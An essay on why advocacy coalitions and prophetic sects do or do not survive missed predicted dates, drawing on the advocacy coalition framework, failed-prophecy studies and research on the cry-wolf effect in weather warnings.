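# How safety advocacy coalitions survive when the timelines they predicted slip

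## What counts as a slipped timeline

A slipped timeline is a predicted milestone that has not arrived by its stated date, or one whose date the forecasters have moved later. People who campaign against a technological danger often attach a date to it. Since 1945, scientists, activists and officials have predicted dates for nuclear war, famine from overpopulation, the exhaustion of oil and, more recently, artificial intelligence that could do nearly all intellectual work. Many of those dates passed without the predicted event, or the forecasters changed them. Some groups fall apart after a slip, while others are still at work decades later. To explain the difference, we need to distinguish the several situations that "they said it would happen by now" can describe.

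### Who has something to lose

An advocacy coalition is a group of organizations and individuals who share a policy goal and coordinate to reach it, though they may differ on much else. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, require only that the coordination be more than trivial. It can range from trading information to drawing up joint plans, so a coalition need not have a name or an office. Its members can include legislators, civil servants, firms, researchers and journalists as well as campaigners. Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues (2025), in *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation*, count private citizens as supporters of a coalition, not members.

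A social movement organization is a single formal group with its own staff, members or budget, so it is smaller and easier to identify than a movement. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, define a movement as a set of opinions in a population in favor of some social change, and distinguish it from the organizations that work for it. By this definition, the American civil rights movement included a large part of the population, while the NAACP and the Congress of Racial Equality were two of the organizations within it. "Survival" therefore has more than one meaning, since an organization can close while its coalition continues, and a movement can exist as opinion without any organization.

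Weible and Nohrstedt list six resources that coalitions use: legal authority, public opinion, information, "mobilizable troops", money and skillful leadership. McCarthy and Zald put money and labor first, and they treat winning over outside publics as one of an organization's main tasks. When a timeline slips, a group whose main work is issuing warnings risks losing credibility with outsiders (whether officials, reporters and the public believe its next statement), money, and members who give their time. It can lose one of these and keep the others. McCarthy and Zald note that some of the people who supply a movement's money or labor may have no commitment to its values. A donor like this could leave after a slip while convinced volunteers stay. Or a foundation could keep paying out a ten-year grant long after reporters have stopped calling.

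### Four kinds of statement with a date in them

Suppose a group warns that satellite collisions will set off a chain reaction of debris and make a band of low orbit unusable. The group could put a date on this in at least four ways.

The group could give a forecast, which attaches a probability to a date, such as "a 40% chance by 2035". It could write a scenario, which describes one course of events in detail so that readers can think it through, as *AI 2027* did in 2025 for advanced AI. Each added detail can only lower the probability of the whole story, so people who write scenarios normally expect the world to depart from them somewhere. The group could also issue a conditional warning, such as "if operators go on leaving dead satellites in place, we will lose the orbit by 2035". This warning makes a claim only about what happens if operators do go on. Or the group could set a campaign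 deadline, such as "governments must agree on a removal rule by 2030". This is a date for action, and the damage might come twenty years later.

The four fail in different ways. A single quiet year cannot refute a forecast of 40%. A conditional warning is wrong only if the condition held and the harm did not occur. A campaign deadline cannot fail as a prediction because it isn't one, but it can put the group in an awkward position. If campaigners said it would be too late after 2030, their supporters have a reason to give up in 2031.

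### Why the most likely year can come so early

Forecasters tend to summarize their beliefs with one year, commonly the median or the mode. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely year. When the forecaster's beliefs are lopsided, the two can be years apart, as in this made-up forecast for the satellite case.

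| Year after the forecast | Chance that the event comes in that year | Chance that it has come by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 16% | 22% |
| 3 | 12% | 34% |
| 4 | 9% | 43% |
| 5 | 8% | 51% |
| 6 | 6% | 57% |
| 7 to 10 | 4% in each year | 73% by year 10 |
| 11 to 20 | 1.5% in each year | 88% by year 20 |
| Later, or never | 12% in total | |

The mode is year 2. The median is year 5, when the running total first passes 50%. The median is later because the distribution has a long tail: the event cannot happen earlier than today, but obstacles could delay it for decades or forever. A forecaster with these beliefs can truthfully say both that year 2 is the most likely year and that there is a 78% chance the orbit will still be open when year 2 ends.

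Suppose year 2 ends without the predicted event and the forecaster learns nothing else. Removing the 22 points of probability on the first two years leaves 78. Half of 78 is 39, and the original forecast reaches 22 plus 39, or 61, at the end of year 7. The median has therefore moved from year 5 to year 7, although the forecaster has not changed their mind. The mode has also moved, to year 3, and it will move one year later after each further year without the event, because in this forecast each later year is no more likely than the one before. To an outsider, the forecaster seems to say "probably next year" every year. That is consistent reasoning from the table above, but a badly overconfident forecaster would sound the same, so the pattern alone is not enough to distinguish them.

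### What can happen to the date

Say the group has predicted that the orbit will be unusable by 2035. Five things might follow.

- The date passes and nothing happens. At the end of 2035 the orbit is open and there is no more debris than before.
- The forecasters move the date before it comes. In 2031 they publish a new estimate of 2042, because collision-avoidance systems work better than they had assumed.
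- The event arrives late, in 2039.
- The event arrives in a weaker form. In 2034 two collisions destroy thirty satellites and insurers raise their prices, but operators keep using the orbit.
- People prevent it. From 2029 operators bring down their dead satellites, and 2035 is quiet because they did.

The orbit could still be open on January 1, 2036 because the danger was never real, because it was four years late, or because the clean-up had worked. All three count as slips if judged only by the date. Waiting is enough to find out whether the danger was only late. Prevention is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the clean-up, which is why people still argue about the year-2000 computer bug.

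Moving the date in advance is also a slip, but it spares the group a disconfirmation, which is the clear failure of a specific prediction in front of the people who believed it. If the event arrives in a weaker form, whether it counts as a miss depends on what the group meant by "unusable". If the group wrote down a test beforehand, for instance that no insurer would cover a satellite in that band, then thirty lost satellites and higher insurance prices are a miss. If it wrote down nothing, the group can reasonably claim the collisions as confirmation, and its critics can reasonably call them a failure.

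The hardest cases are those in which one kind of statement turns into another on its way to the public. Suppose the group gave a 40% chance by 2035 and a newspaper reported that scientists expected to lose the orbit by 2035. When 2036 begins with the orbit open, the group has seen the outcome that it thought more likely, at 60%. Its forecast has not failed. Readers of the newspaper have watched a promise fail all the same, and the group will pay for it in credibility. (It may deserve some of this, if it enjoyed the headline at the time and asked for no correction.)

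The quiet year is still some evidence against the group's forecast. Suppose a rival gave the same event a 5% chance, and an onlooker initially thought the group and the rival equally likely to have the odds right. The group gave the quiet outcome 60% and the rival gave it 95%, so the onlooker's confidence in the group should drop from 50% to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.95), or about 39%. That loss is modest, and the group can reasonably reply that it only said 40%. The reply is much weaker after five separate warnings at 40% have all passed quietly. If the rival said 5% each time, the same arithmetic leaves the onlooker's confidence in the group at about 9%.

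Partial remedies also make a warning hard to judge. Suppose a group warned that the orbit would be lost by 2035 unless every operator fitted removal devices, about half of them did, and the orbit stayed open. The warning was wrong as worded, because many operators did nothing and the orbit was not lost. Supporters will still say that the campaign prevented the disaster. The group may have been right about the danger but overestimated how much of the remedy was necessary.

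### When a coalition can give up its date

Whether a slip breaks a coalition should depend partly on the role the date played in its argument. One way to think about this is the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier set out in *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988) and developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith. They wanted to explain how policy on a subject changes over a decade or more, starting with the beliefs that hold each rival coalition together.

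Those beliefs come in three layers, which Kammerer and Ingold (2025), in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, rank by how easily they change. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about how to organize society, such as how far the state should intervene, and they hardly change. Policy core beliefs apply those convictions to the problems of one field. Secondary beliefs concern instruments, such as particular measures, monitoring and finance. In the satellite coalition, a willingness to restrain business for later generations would be deep core. The view that debris is a grave danger and that an international body should control launches would be policy core. Whether that body should use fees or quotas would be secondary.

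Sabatier (1991) argued in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process* that coalitions form around policy core beliefs, which people resist changing, so most of what a coalition learns from experience alters only its secondary beliefs. Weible and Nohrstedt state the corresponding hypothesis that a coalition will give up secondary beliefs before it admits a weakness in its policy core.

A date is a claim about how serious and how near a problem is, and it could belong to either the policy core or the secondary layer. One test is to push the date back fifteen years and see whether the demand still follows. A group that wants satellites inspected and a fund for removing dead ones can change its date from 2035 to 2050 and keep its program, perhaps with less urgency, so its date is secondary. The date is part of the policy core for a group that wants an immediate stop to all launches because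 it thinks the orbit has three years left and no slower measure could work in time. With fifteen more years, that group would lose its reason for preferring a ban to inspection.

The framework predicts that a coalition should survive a slip if the date was a secondary belief, because it can drop the date and keep what its members agree on. The coalition is in danger if its policy case rested on the date. Its members should then first dispute that anything failed, and the alliance should run into trouble if they can no longer keep up the dispute. That later trouble is more an inference from the framework than a stated part of it. The prediction also covers only the alliance. A coalition could hold together on its policy core and still lose donors who gave because of the date.

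Conflict with opponents is another reason to expect some coalitions to hold together. Sabatier and his colleagues used "devil shift" for the tendency to exaggerate how powerful and malicious one's opponents are, and Weible and Nohrstedt count it among the things that help allies act together in a bitter conflict. A missed date invites mockery from opponents, which might strengthen a coalition that the miss would otherwise have weakened.

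The prediction is uncertain because the evidence for the layered picture is mixed. In 1991 Sabatier reported that early applications had confirmed the stability of coalitions but had raised doubts about the hierarchy of beliefs and about the framework's neglect of interests. Two decades later Weible and Nohrstedt summarized tests that had found both stable membership and defection. Gerstenberg and Schnapp take the objection furthest in *Instruments as Belief-Driven Entities* (2025), arguing that a change in secondary beliefs can itself change core ones. If they are right, dropping a date is less safe than it looks, because members who have accepted that the danger is fifteen years further off may later come to doubt that it calls for an international regulator.

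Kammerer and Ingold's research suggests that shared beliefs are only part of what brings allies together. They studied Swiss climate policy through surveys and public consultations at three points between 2004 and 2022, and modeled how working relationships and beliefs changed together. Organizations chose partners who thought as they did, as the framework suggests they would. But they also worked together whether or not they shared policy core beliefs, and those who worked together grew more alike in those beliefs. A coalition with years of joint work might therefore survive the loss of an argument that would have ended a newer coalition. Self-interest can also hold a coalition together. Policy & Politics' *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (2026) summarizes research by Pechmann and Hinkel, who add "material beliefs" to the framework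 to account for what actors stand to gain. A company that sells removal devices has a reason to stay in the satellite coalition whatever happens to the forecast.

For groups that warn about technology, the most serious limit of Sabatier's hypotheses is that they describe fields in which the sides have had years to form. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) expect beliefs to be fluid and poorly connected when a disruptive technology first reaches the political agenda. They also expect secondary beliefs to shape who works with whom at least as much as policy core beliefs do. In such a young coalition, a shared date may be one of the few things the members have in common. Losing it could then break up the alliance, even though every demand would in principle survive a delay of fifteen years.

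## Do groups outlive a failed prophecy?

Researchers have studied failed predictions most closely in religious sects, because a sect may name an exact day and its members may quit their jobs or dig shelters to prepare for it. For decades the standard account was *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They argued that committed believers keep their belief after the prophecy fails and try harder than before to win converts. If they were right, a missed date would be little threat to a group's core members. But most later researchers did not find this increase in recruiting, and the original case now looks very different from the published account.

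### The claim that believers recruit harder

The argument rests on cognitive dissonance, Festinger's name for the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with something else they know or have done. Suppose someone quits a job because they expect a flood, and the flood does not come. Dropping the belief would end the conflict, but it would also mean admitting that they quit for nothing. Explaining the failure away hurts less, but it is hard to keep up alone. Each new convert makes the explanation seem more credible, so the believer looks for converts.

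The three psychologists expected this only under five conditions, which Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When The Bombs Drop*, set out before testing them on another group:

1. Members hold the belief with deep conviction, and it bears on how they act.
2. They have taken important steps because of it that they cannot easily undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
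4. The evidence that it failed is undeniable.
5. Members have the support of fellow believers.

For their own test, the psychologists studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that beings from space wrote messages through her hand. Martin announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would collect the believers first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group posing as believers and waited with the others. No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been refusing most interviews now contacted the press themselves, and the psychologists took this as the recruiting they had predicted.

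### What the archive added

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's papers, including a box only recently unsealed, and with the UFO magazines of the 1950s. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. From April 1954, Martin's messages included instructions to spread the news. In August her most important follower, the physician Charles Laughead, sent more than fifty editors and publishers a letter with a warning and an announcement of a book of Martin's teachings. Festinger and his co-authors wrote that apparently none of them printed the warning, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*.

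The psychologists also counted similar events in opposite ways. In early December, Martin and another believer spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery-lot salesman who called at the house. The psychologists treated this as part of the quiet period. When Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half on December 18, they cited this as an example of the new fervor. Some of Kelly's liveliest evidence of early recruiting comes from December 18 and 19, after one promised pick-up had already failed, so a defender of their account could call it a response to that first disappointment. The letter and the planned book are harder to explain this way because they date from the summer.

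The group broke up within a few weeks of the 21st, as Discover noted using only the book. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She went on channeling messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra, and her later followers compiled 24 volumes of teachings. Kelly found nothing in them that defended the flood prophecy or the message that had explained its failure.

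The observers also influenced the reaction they reported. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he played along. On the night of the 20th he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with doubt and asked for help, and Laughead replied that he had given up too much to doubt now. Riecken then went back in and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the light. Researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, so it is hard to say what the group would have done without them.

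Kelly's critics accept much of this but dispute how widely it applies. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that the focus on recruiting was narrow, and that Martin and the Laugheads had become more committed to UFO belief after the failure. Kelly had argued that general belief in UFOs should not count. When Festinger and his colleagues described the failed belief of William Miller's followers, they meant the expectation that Christ would return in 1844, not Christianity itself. By the same standard, only continued belief in Martin's flood and its explanation would support their theory. That standard seems right for testing the theory, but Gulyas's point matters for advocacy groups, because a person can stop believing in a predicted date and in whoever predicted it, and still work for the larger cause.

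Another defense concerns cognitive dissonance itself. Cindy Harmon-Jones and her co-author, in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), answered a *New Yorker* article that had questioned the theory. They point to thousands of later experiments, and they say that the original theory never implied that belief always grows stronger after a failure or stays so forever. In one experiment they cite, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later expressed stronger belief in his divinity. A large replication in 2024 had a more mixed result. People who wrote an essay against their own views did move toward the essay, but those who felt free to refuse did not move further, as the theory says they should. (The two authors reply that even the people with supposedly little choice felt fairly free.)

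Dissonance could be entirely real without settling whether groups last, because the experiments measure individuals, and a group can dissolve while some of its members privately become more convinced. Kelly's evidence that Martin's group collapsed is well supported, but the conclusion that everyone in it stopped believing is partly an inference from their later silence. He found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted, and most of the other members are known only by pseudonyms.

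### Sects that kept their belief and stopped recruiting

The first attempt to repeat the study gave a different result. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported in 1962 on a Pentecostal church whose prophet, "Mrs. Shepard", had led its members to expect a nuclear attack. As Balch and colleagues summarize the case, 135 people went into fallout shelters, and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days, until Mrs. Shepard told them to come out. Their belief was still firm, and they said that God had been testing them and using them to warn an apathetic world. Reporters were waiting for them, but they did not try to convert anyone.

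Hardyck and Braden suggested two reasons. The public had not ridiculed this church much, so its members had less need to justify themselves. The members also supported one another so strongly that they did not need converts for reassurance. If so, a close and confident group might recruit less after a failed prophecy than a less secure one.

Balch and his colleagues were better placed to observe the group they studied, because they were in the shelters when the predicted date passed. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a breakaway sect called the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant. He predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980, and about 150 people in four states made plans to enter shelters. The sect met all five conditions. Some members had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen, many had run up large bills for their shelters,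 and Jensen had staked the truth of his teaching on the date.

Almost nobody in the largest shelter remarked on it when 5:55 passed. Around 8:30 a large group, including one of the researchers, went out to dinner and did not mention the bombs. Jensen moved the date to May 7, then to May 22 or 23, and fewer people believed him each time. About 80 people had come to the sect's feast on the eve of the predicted war, but only 36 came to the first meeting after it, on May 16. Jensen brought a box of his books to that meeting and urged everyone to teach as they never had before, but nobody took a copy. By late September attendance had fallen to 11.

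Most of those who stayed away had not stopped believing. After six months, Balch and colleagues could find only four people in Missoula who had rejected Jensen's claims about himself. Others had come to the April feast only as friends or relatives, had left town to escape the quarrels, or were exhausted. But outside Montana, the whole Arkansas group left, as did all but three believers in Colorado and all but perhaps two in Wyoming.

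Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, counted twenty specific predictions by the leaders of Jensen's sect between 1979 and 1995. One was that Halley's comet would hit the earth in 1986. Jensen's deputy, Neal Chase, made the last eighteen, mostly about a nuclear bomb in New York. Much as Festinger would have expected, the two leaders sent out new press releases and gave interviews after each failure, and Chase eventually claimed "a 100 percent track record". The members stored less food, made fewer plans and were less upset each time. By 1986 they were hedging in advance, saying for instance that Jensen was only a man and might be mistaken. An outsider who listened only to the leaders would therefore have badly overestimated the members' remaining confidence.

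Balch and his co-authors collected seven kinds of excuse that Jensen and Chase gave for failed predictions: the event had happened on a spiritual plane; another event had fulfilled the prediction; the calculation was slightly off; it was only a fallible human prediction, not a prophecy; they had a duty to warn people even though they were unsure; God had granted a reprieve; and it was a test of faith. Chase once predicted that New York would be destroyed on November 29, 1992. When terrorists set off an ordinary bomb at the World Trade Center three months later, he found a verse in the Book of Daniel that added "a season" to his date.

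The sect still existed in 1996, but it had changed. In 1994 it had 66 members in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere, which was probably a little over half of the 150 or so who had planned to enter shelters. Members now spent their time on a television program, Sunday services and a twelve-person council that followed *Robert's Rules of Order*. The researchers call this goal displacement, meaning that an organization replaces its original aim with one that is easier to achieve. They found no evidence that the failed dates had directly caused the new bureaucracy, although some former council members thought its purpose was to keep people busy as the predictions lost influence. More people left in the 1990s, mainly over doctrine and the council's interference in their private lives.

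Jehovah's Witnesses are a far larger group that has also expected the end more than once. Kelly cites two studies, Joseph Zygmunt's from 1970 and Singelenberg's from 1989, the second of Dutch Witnesses and the prophecy for 1975. Both found that recruiting suffered after a failure. Yet the Witnesses are still a worldwide organization. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, argues that their governing body, the Watch Tower Society, does not understand prophecy as a prediction that can fail, and he traces how it has reworked its calculations, including a new chronology in 1935. On this view, a wrong date is an error in reading scripture and does not discredit scripture itself.

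### How many groups last

This evidence does not establish a survival rate, and scholars disagree sharply about what the rate would be. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, held that groups generally do not fall apart after a failed prediction. He thought that Festinger and his colleagues had misunderstood how such groups work. A worldview, rituals and friendships help hold a sect together along with the prediction, but outsiders notice the date because they do not share these other ties.

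Melton described two things groups do after a prophecy fails. They gather to pray, sing and encourage one another, which he calls reaffirmation, and they decide that the event did take place, but invisibly, which he calls spiritualization. The Millerites, one of his examples, did both. William Miller, who had an estimated 50,000 followers, expected Christ to return first in 1843 and then in 1844. He admitted his error after the last date, October 22, 1844, passed. Hiram Edson, an Adventist leader in Port Gibson, New York, prayed with those who had stayed through the night and then set out to comfort the others. On the way he decided that on the predicted day Christ had entered the inner room of a temple in heaven instead of coming to earth. The people who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists. Others set new dates, including one in 1854 that gave rise to another church, but fewer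 people accepted the next date after each disappointment.

Festinger and his co-authors wrote that Miller's movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton replied that several million Millerites were alive in his own day. The two sides are partly counting different things. A movement can break up as an organization and still leave behind a small group that grows enormous a century later, so the present size of the Adventist church doesn't show how many of the 50,000 stayed.

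In 1999 the sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the literature and was more careful than Melton about Martin's group, which had contained so many researchers, but he still concluded that many groups survive. Kelly (2025) re-examined the published cases in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* and concluded instead that groups most often end. According to the summary in Kelly's archival article, two of the five groups Melton had cited as survivors disintegrated at once, another lost many of its members, and the fate of a fourth cannot be verified. Dawson had counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although it was defunct according to his own source.

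Kelly's broader objection is survivorship bias. Groups that died left few records, so scholars judge mostly from those that lasted. Suppose that 100 sects miss a date and 20 of them survive. Survivors keep archives and answer letters, so scholars might hear of 18 of those 20 but only 8 of the 80 that died. A careful reader of the literature would then put the survival rate at 69% (18 of 26), when the true rate is 20%. Kelly's recount corrects mistakes about the published cases, but it can't include groups that nobody wrote about. If most of those died, the true survival rate is lower than even his count suggests.

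However, a high rate of collapse after failed prophecies would not show that the failures caused it, because small groups of this kind often collapse anyway. Kelly himself quotes the historian Greg Eghigian on the local flying-saucer clubs of the period, which were troubled by personality conflicts and resentment over rank, and some of which lasted no more than a few months. Measuring the effect of a missed date would require comparing groups that missed one with similar groups that never set one, and neither side in this dispute offers that comparison. It seems safe to say that small sects often end soon after their date and that Melton was too confident, but it is still unclear how much the missed date contributes.

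### What helped a group to last

The studies contain clues about which groups survive. Balch and colleagues compared the sect they studied with the two earlier ones and concluded that the circumstances in which members learned the prophecy had failed mattered more than the members' individual psychology.

| Group | When the date passed | Explanation | Beliefs beyond the date | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
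| Martin's group, 1954 | Most members in one house | Within hours | UFO and occult ideas, also available elsewhere | Broke up within weeks |
| Mrs. Shepard's church | Several shelters linked by intercom, each with a strong leader | Leaders could answer doubts at once, and met the press with the members | Pentecostal Christianity | Belief firm in later interviews |
| Jensen's sect, 1980 | Scattered over four states, with no plan for keeping in touch | Changing accounts by word of mouth; no full meeting for 17 days | Baha'i teachings more than a century old | Demoralized and smaller, still active in 1996 |

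Balch and his colleagues put most weight on how quickly the leader explains the failure. Jensen was silent for days, which gave his followers time to drift away, and by the time he rallied them they were already quarreling. Speed plausibly explains morale, but it is a much weaker explanation of survival. Martin explained the failure within hours and her group was gone in weeks, while Jensen's sect had the worst communication of the three and lasted at least sixteen years. The researchers also relied on the 1956 book when they described Martin's group as confident, a description Kelly has since undermined. That leaves Mrs. Shepard's church as the main evidence that speed helps, and its leaders had other advantages.

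The evidence that social support helps sustain belief is better. Jensen's believers in Missoula, who saw one another constantly, mostly kept their faith, while those in small, distant groups mostly lost it. In Martin's group, those who were alone when the date passed were the most likely to leave. Neither comparison isolates the effect of social support, because people far from a leader may have been less committed from the start.

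Practical and mental preparation both matter. Mrs. Shepard's church had its intercom before anything went wrong, while Jensen had given no thought to what his followers should do if the bombs did not fall. By 1986 his members had prepared themselves mentally. They had voiced doubts in advance and made few sacrifices they might regret, and the comet's miss hardly disturbed them. But they had protected themselves by taking the prediction less seriously, which would do great harm to a group whose purpose is to get people to act on a warning.

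A purpose wider than the predicted date is the condition that best fits the groups that lasted. Jensen's followers could say that they had neglected the basic Baha'i teachings and return to them. The Adventists still had the Bible and the hope of a second coming. For Martin's followers, as Balch and colleagues read the case, belief in the prediction was the only basis of membership. In Kelly's recount, groups that drew their prophecy from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than groups that relied on a leader's own revelations. A believer could decide that Miller had misread the Book of Daniel and still trust the book, but a follower who rejected Martin's messages had no other source to turn to. This agrees with the expectation from Sabatier's framework that a coalition can give up a secondary belief more easily than a core one. However, groups with old scriptures may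 also last because they draw on larger and more settled communities.

### How far advocacy groups resemble sects

Some of this should also apply to groups that warn of a technological danger. They too have a core who have given up careers, a fringe who joined with friends, and leaders who have the most to lose from admitting a mistake. If the sects are a guide, after a prediction clearly fails the fringe will leave first, scattered members will leave faster than those who meet often, and volunteers will stop recruiting even if the spokespeople sound as sure as ever. Groups with no purpose beyond their predicted date, like some peak-oil groups, should be the least likely to survive.

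The comparison is weaker for the prediction itself. Festinger's third and fourth conditions require a specific claim and an undeniable failure. Jensen's prediction met both because it named the exact minute. A forecast of a 40% chance by 2035 meets neither, so members of a group that made it may feel little dissonance when 2036 arrives. They have usually risked less as well. Someone who donated $50 has less to justify than someone who sold a house, and can more easily change their mind or leave.

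Unlike Jensen's sect, an advocacy group also depends on outsiders. Melton's spiritualization works because only members have to accept it. A campaign that told a legislature that the famine had occurred on a spiritual plane would lose its credibility there. It has to offer reasons that an official with no loyalty to it can check. Several of Jensen's excuses have respectable secular versions: that the calculation was a few years off, that it was right to warn under uncertainty, or that the warning itself prevented the disaster. Martin's message about the light was also a claim of prevention, but nobody could check it. An advocacy group needs evidence that outsiders can examine, such as a repaired dam that engineers can inspect to estimate what would have happened without the repair.

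The resemblance between these sects and secular groups that warn of disaster is not evidence that the secular warnings are irrational. Researchers chose the sects because their prophecies failed, so the sample contains no group that was right, and we can't use it to estimate how often people who warn of disaster are wrong. A group's behavior after a missed date also doesn't reveal much about the danger. Jensen took his date for nuclear war from the Book of Revelation and the measurements of pyramids, while governments were also planning for such a war. A physicist who had studied false alarms in missile-warning systems and named the same year would have been just as wrong about the date, and might have lost just as many supporters. We would have to examine the warning systems to judge whether the physicist's warning was reasonable.

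## What a missed date does to credibility

A group is credible when listeners believe it is reliable, meaning that the events it predicts happen about as often as it says they will. If a group gave twenty separate events a 40% chance each and eight of them happened, it looks reliable, even though an opponent could publish a list of the twelve that didn't.

People easily confuse credibility with liking, attention or agreement. A senator can like a campaigner and think she has terrible judgment. An editor can put a forecast on the front page because it is frightening, without believing it. A voter can support satellite inspections and still think the people demanding them are cranks. A group that counts its headlines or petition signatures after a missed date could therefore be losing credibility without noticing.

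### How much trust a miss should cost

In the satellite example, an onlooker's confidence in a group fell from 50% to 39% after a 40% forecast missed. The same calculation works for other numbers if the alternative is an unreliable group, whose predicted events happen 5% of the time whatever chance it states. Confidence is easiest to update as odds, with 50% becoming 1 to 1. After a miss, the onlooker multiplies these odds by the chance of a miss if the group is reliable, divided by the chance of a miss if it is not. For a stated 40%, the multiplier is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. For a stated 90%, it is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and confidence drops from 50% to about 10%.

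The damage also depends on how much the listener trusted the group beforehand. This table gives the listener's confidence after one miss.

| Chance of disaster the listener heard | Began at 90% confidence | Began at 50% | Began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 85% | 39% | 7% |
| 90% | 49% | 10% | 1% |
| 99% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Certain | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Allies who heard 40% hardly change their minds after a miss, so a group that asks its friends how much harm the miss did will get a misleadingly comforting answer. When a headline turns a 40% chance into a certainty, the group loses all its credibility, as in the bottom row of the table, instead of the small amount it deserved to lose, shown in the top row. No later success could repair that, because credibility of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by. Real listeners usually suspect that someone has garbled the message, so the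 99% row is probably closer to what happens.

A correct warning has a larger effect than a miss. If an event with a stated 40% chance happens, the multiplier is 0.40/0.05, or 8, and confidence rises from 50% to 89%. That makes up for about four and a half misses. If the stated chance is 90%, a hit makes up for only about one and a third misses. A group that repeatedly warns of separate, moderately likely events can therefore miss more often than not and still gain credibility. This helps little if a group is warning about one large catastrophe, because it may issue several dated warnings and never have a hit.

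### What people do after false alarms

This arithmetic describes how a careful listener should react, but the best evidence on how people do react comes from weather warnings, particularly tornado warnings in the United States, about three in four of which are false alarms. Forecasters worry about a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, cite the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 work for this idea, but note that much of the later research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect.

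Some of the strongest evidence that false alarms make people less responsive to later warnings comes from tornado casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Other things being equal, a rise of one standard deviation in the ratio (a typical difference between areas) went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, so it is an inference that people had stopped responding.

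Trainor and his colleagues interviewed 804 residents by telephone after 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010, within a month of each. People were less likely to have acted on the latest warning in counties where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. The researchers estimated that a share ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter. Yet people seemed unaware of how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency in the area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of these areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. People may form a habit of ignoring sirens without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some other way that affects both the false-alarm rate and the response. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and the researchers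 urge caution about the result.

An experiment can rule out differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road-maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. Most of the students got advice from a computer aid on when to salt. The researchers varied how cautious the aid was, and half of the students who got advice also saw the probability of a freeze. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details for the 354 students analyzed. Eighteen of the nights were freezing.

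| Chance of a freeze at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Students' trust (1 to 6) | Influence of the advice (1 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students with the most cautious aid trusted it least and made worse decisions than the other students. This cry-wolf effect was moderate, and the false-alarm rates covered a narrow range, from 53% to 68%. The least cautious aid gave few false alarms but missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Students said they trusted it slightly more than any other aid, yet its advice had no measurable influence on them, which a survey of trust alone would not have shown.

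Stating the probability helped more than cutting false alarms. Among students whose decision aid advised salting at a 20% chance of a freeze, those who also saw the probability followed the advice more, and their decisions had an average expected cost of $991 a night instead of $1,050. Raising the aid's threshold to 30% to cut false alarms, without showing a probability, made no difference that LeClerc could distinguish from chance. But stating a low probability can also discourage action. In related experiments, LeClerc found that when the chance of a freeze was around 20% and salting was barely worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature.

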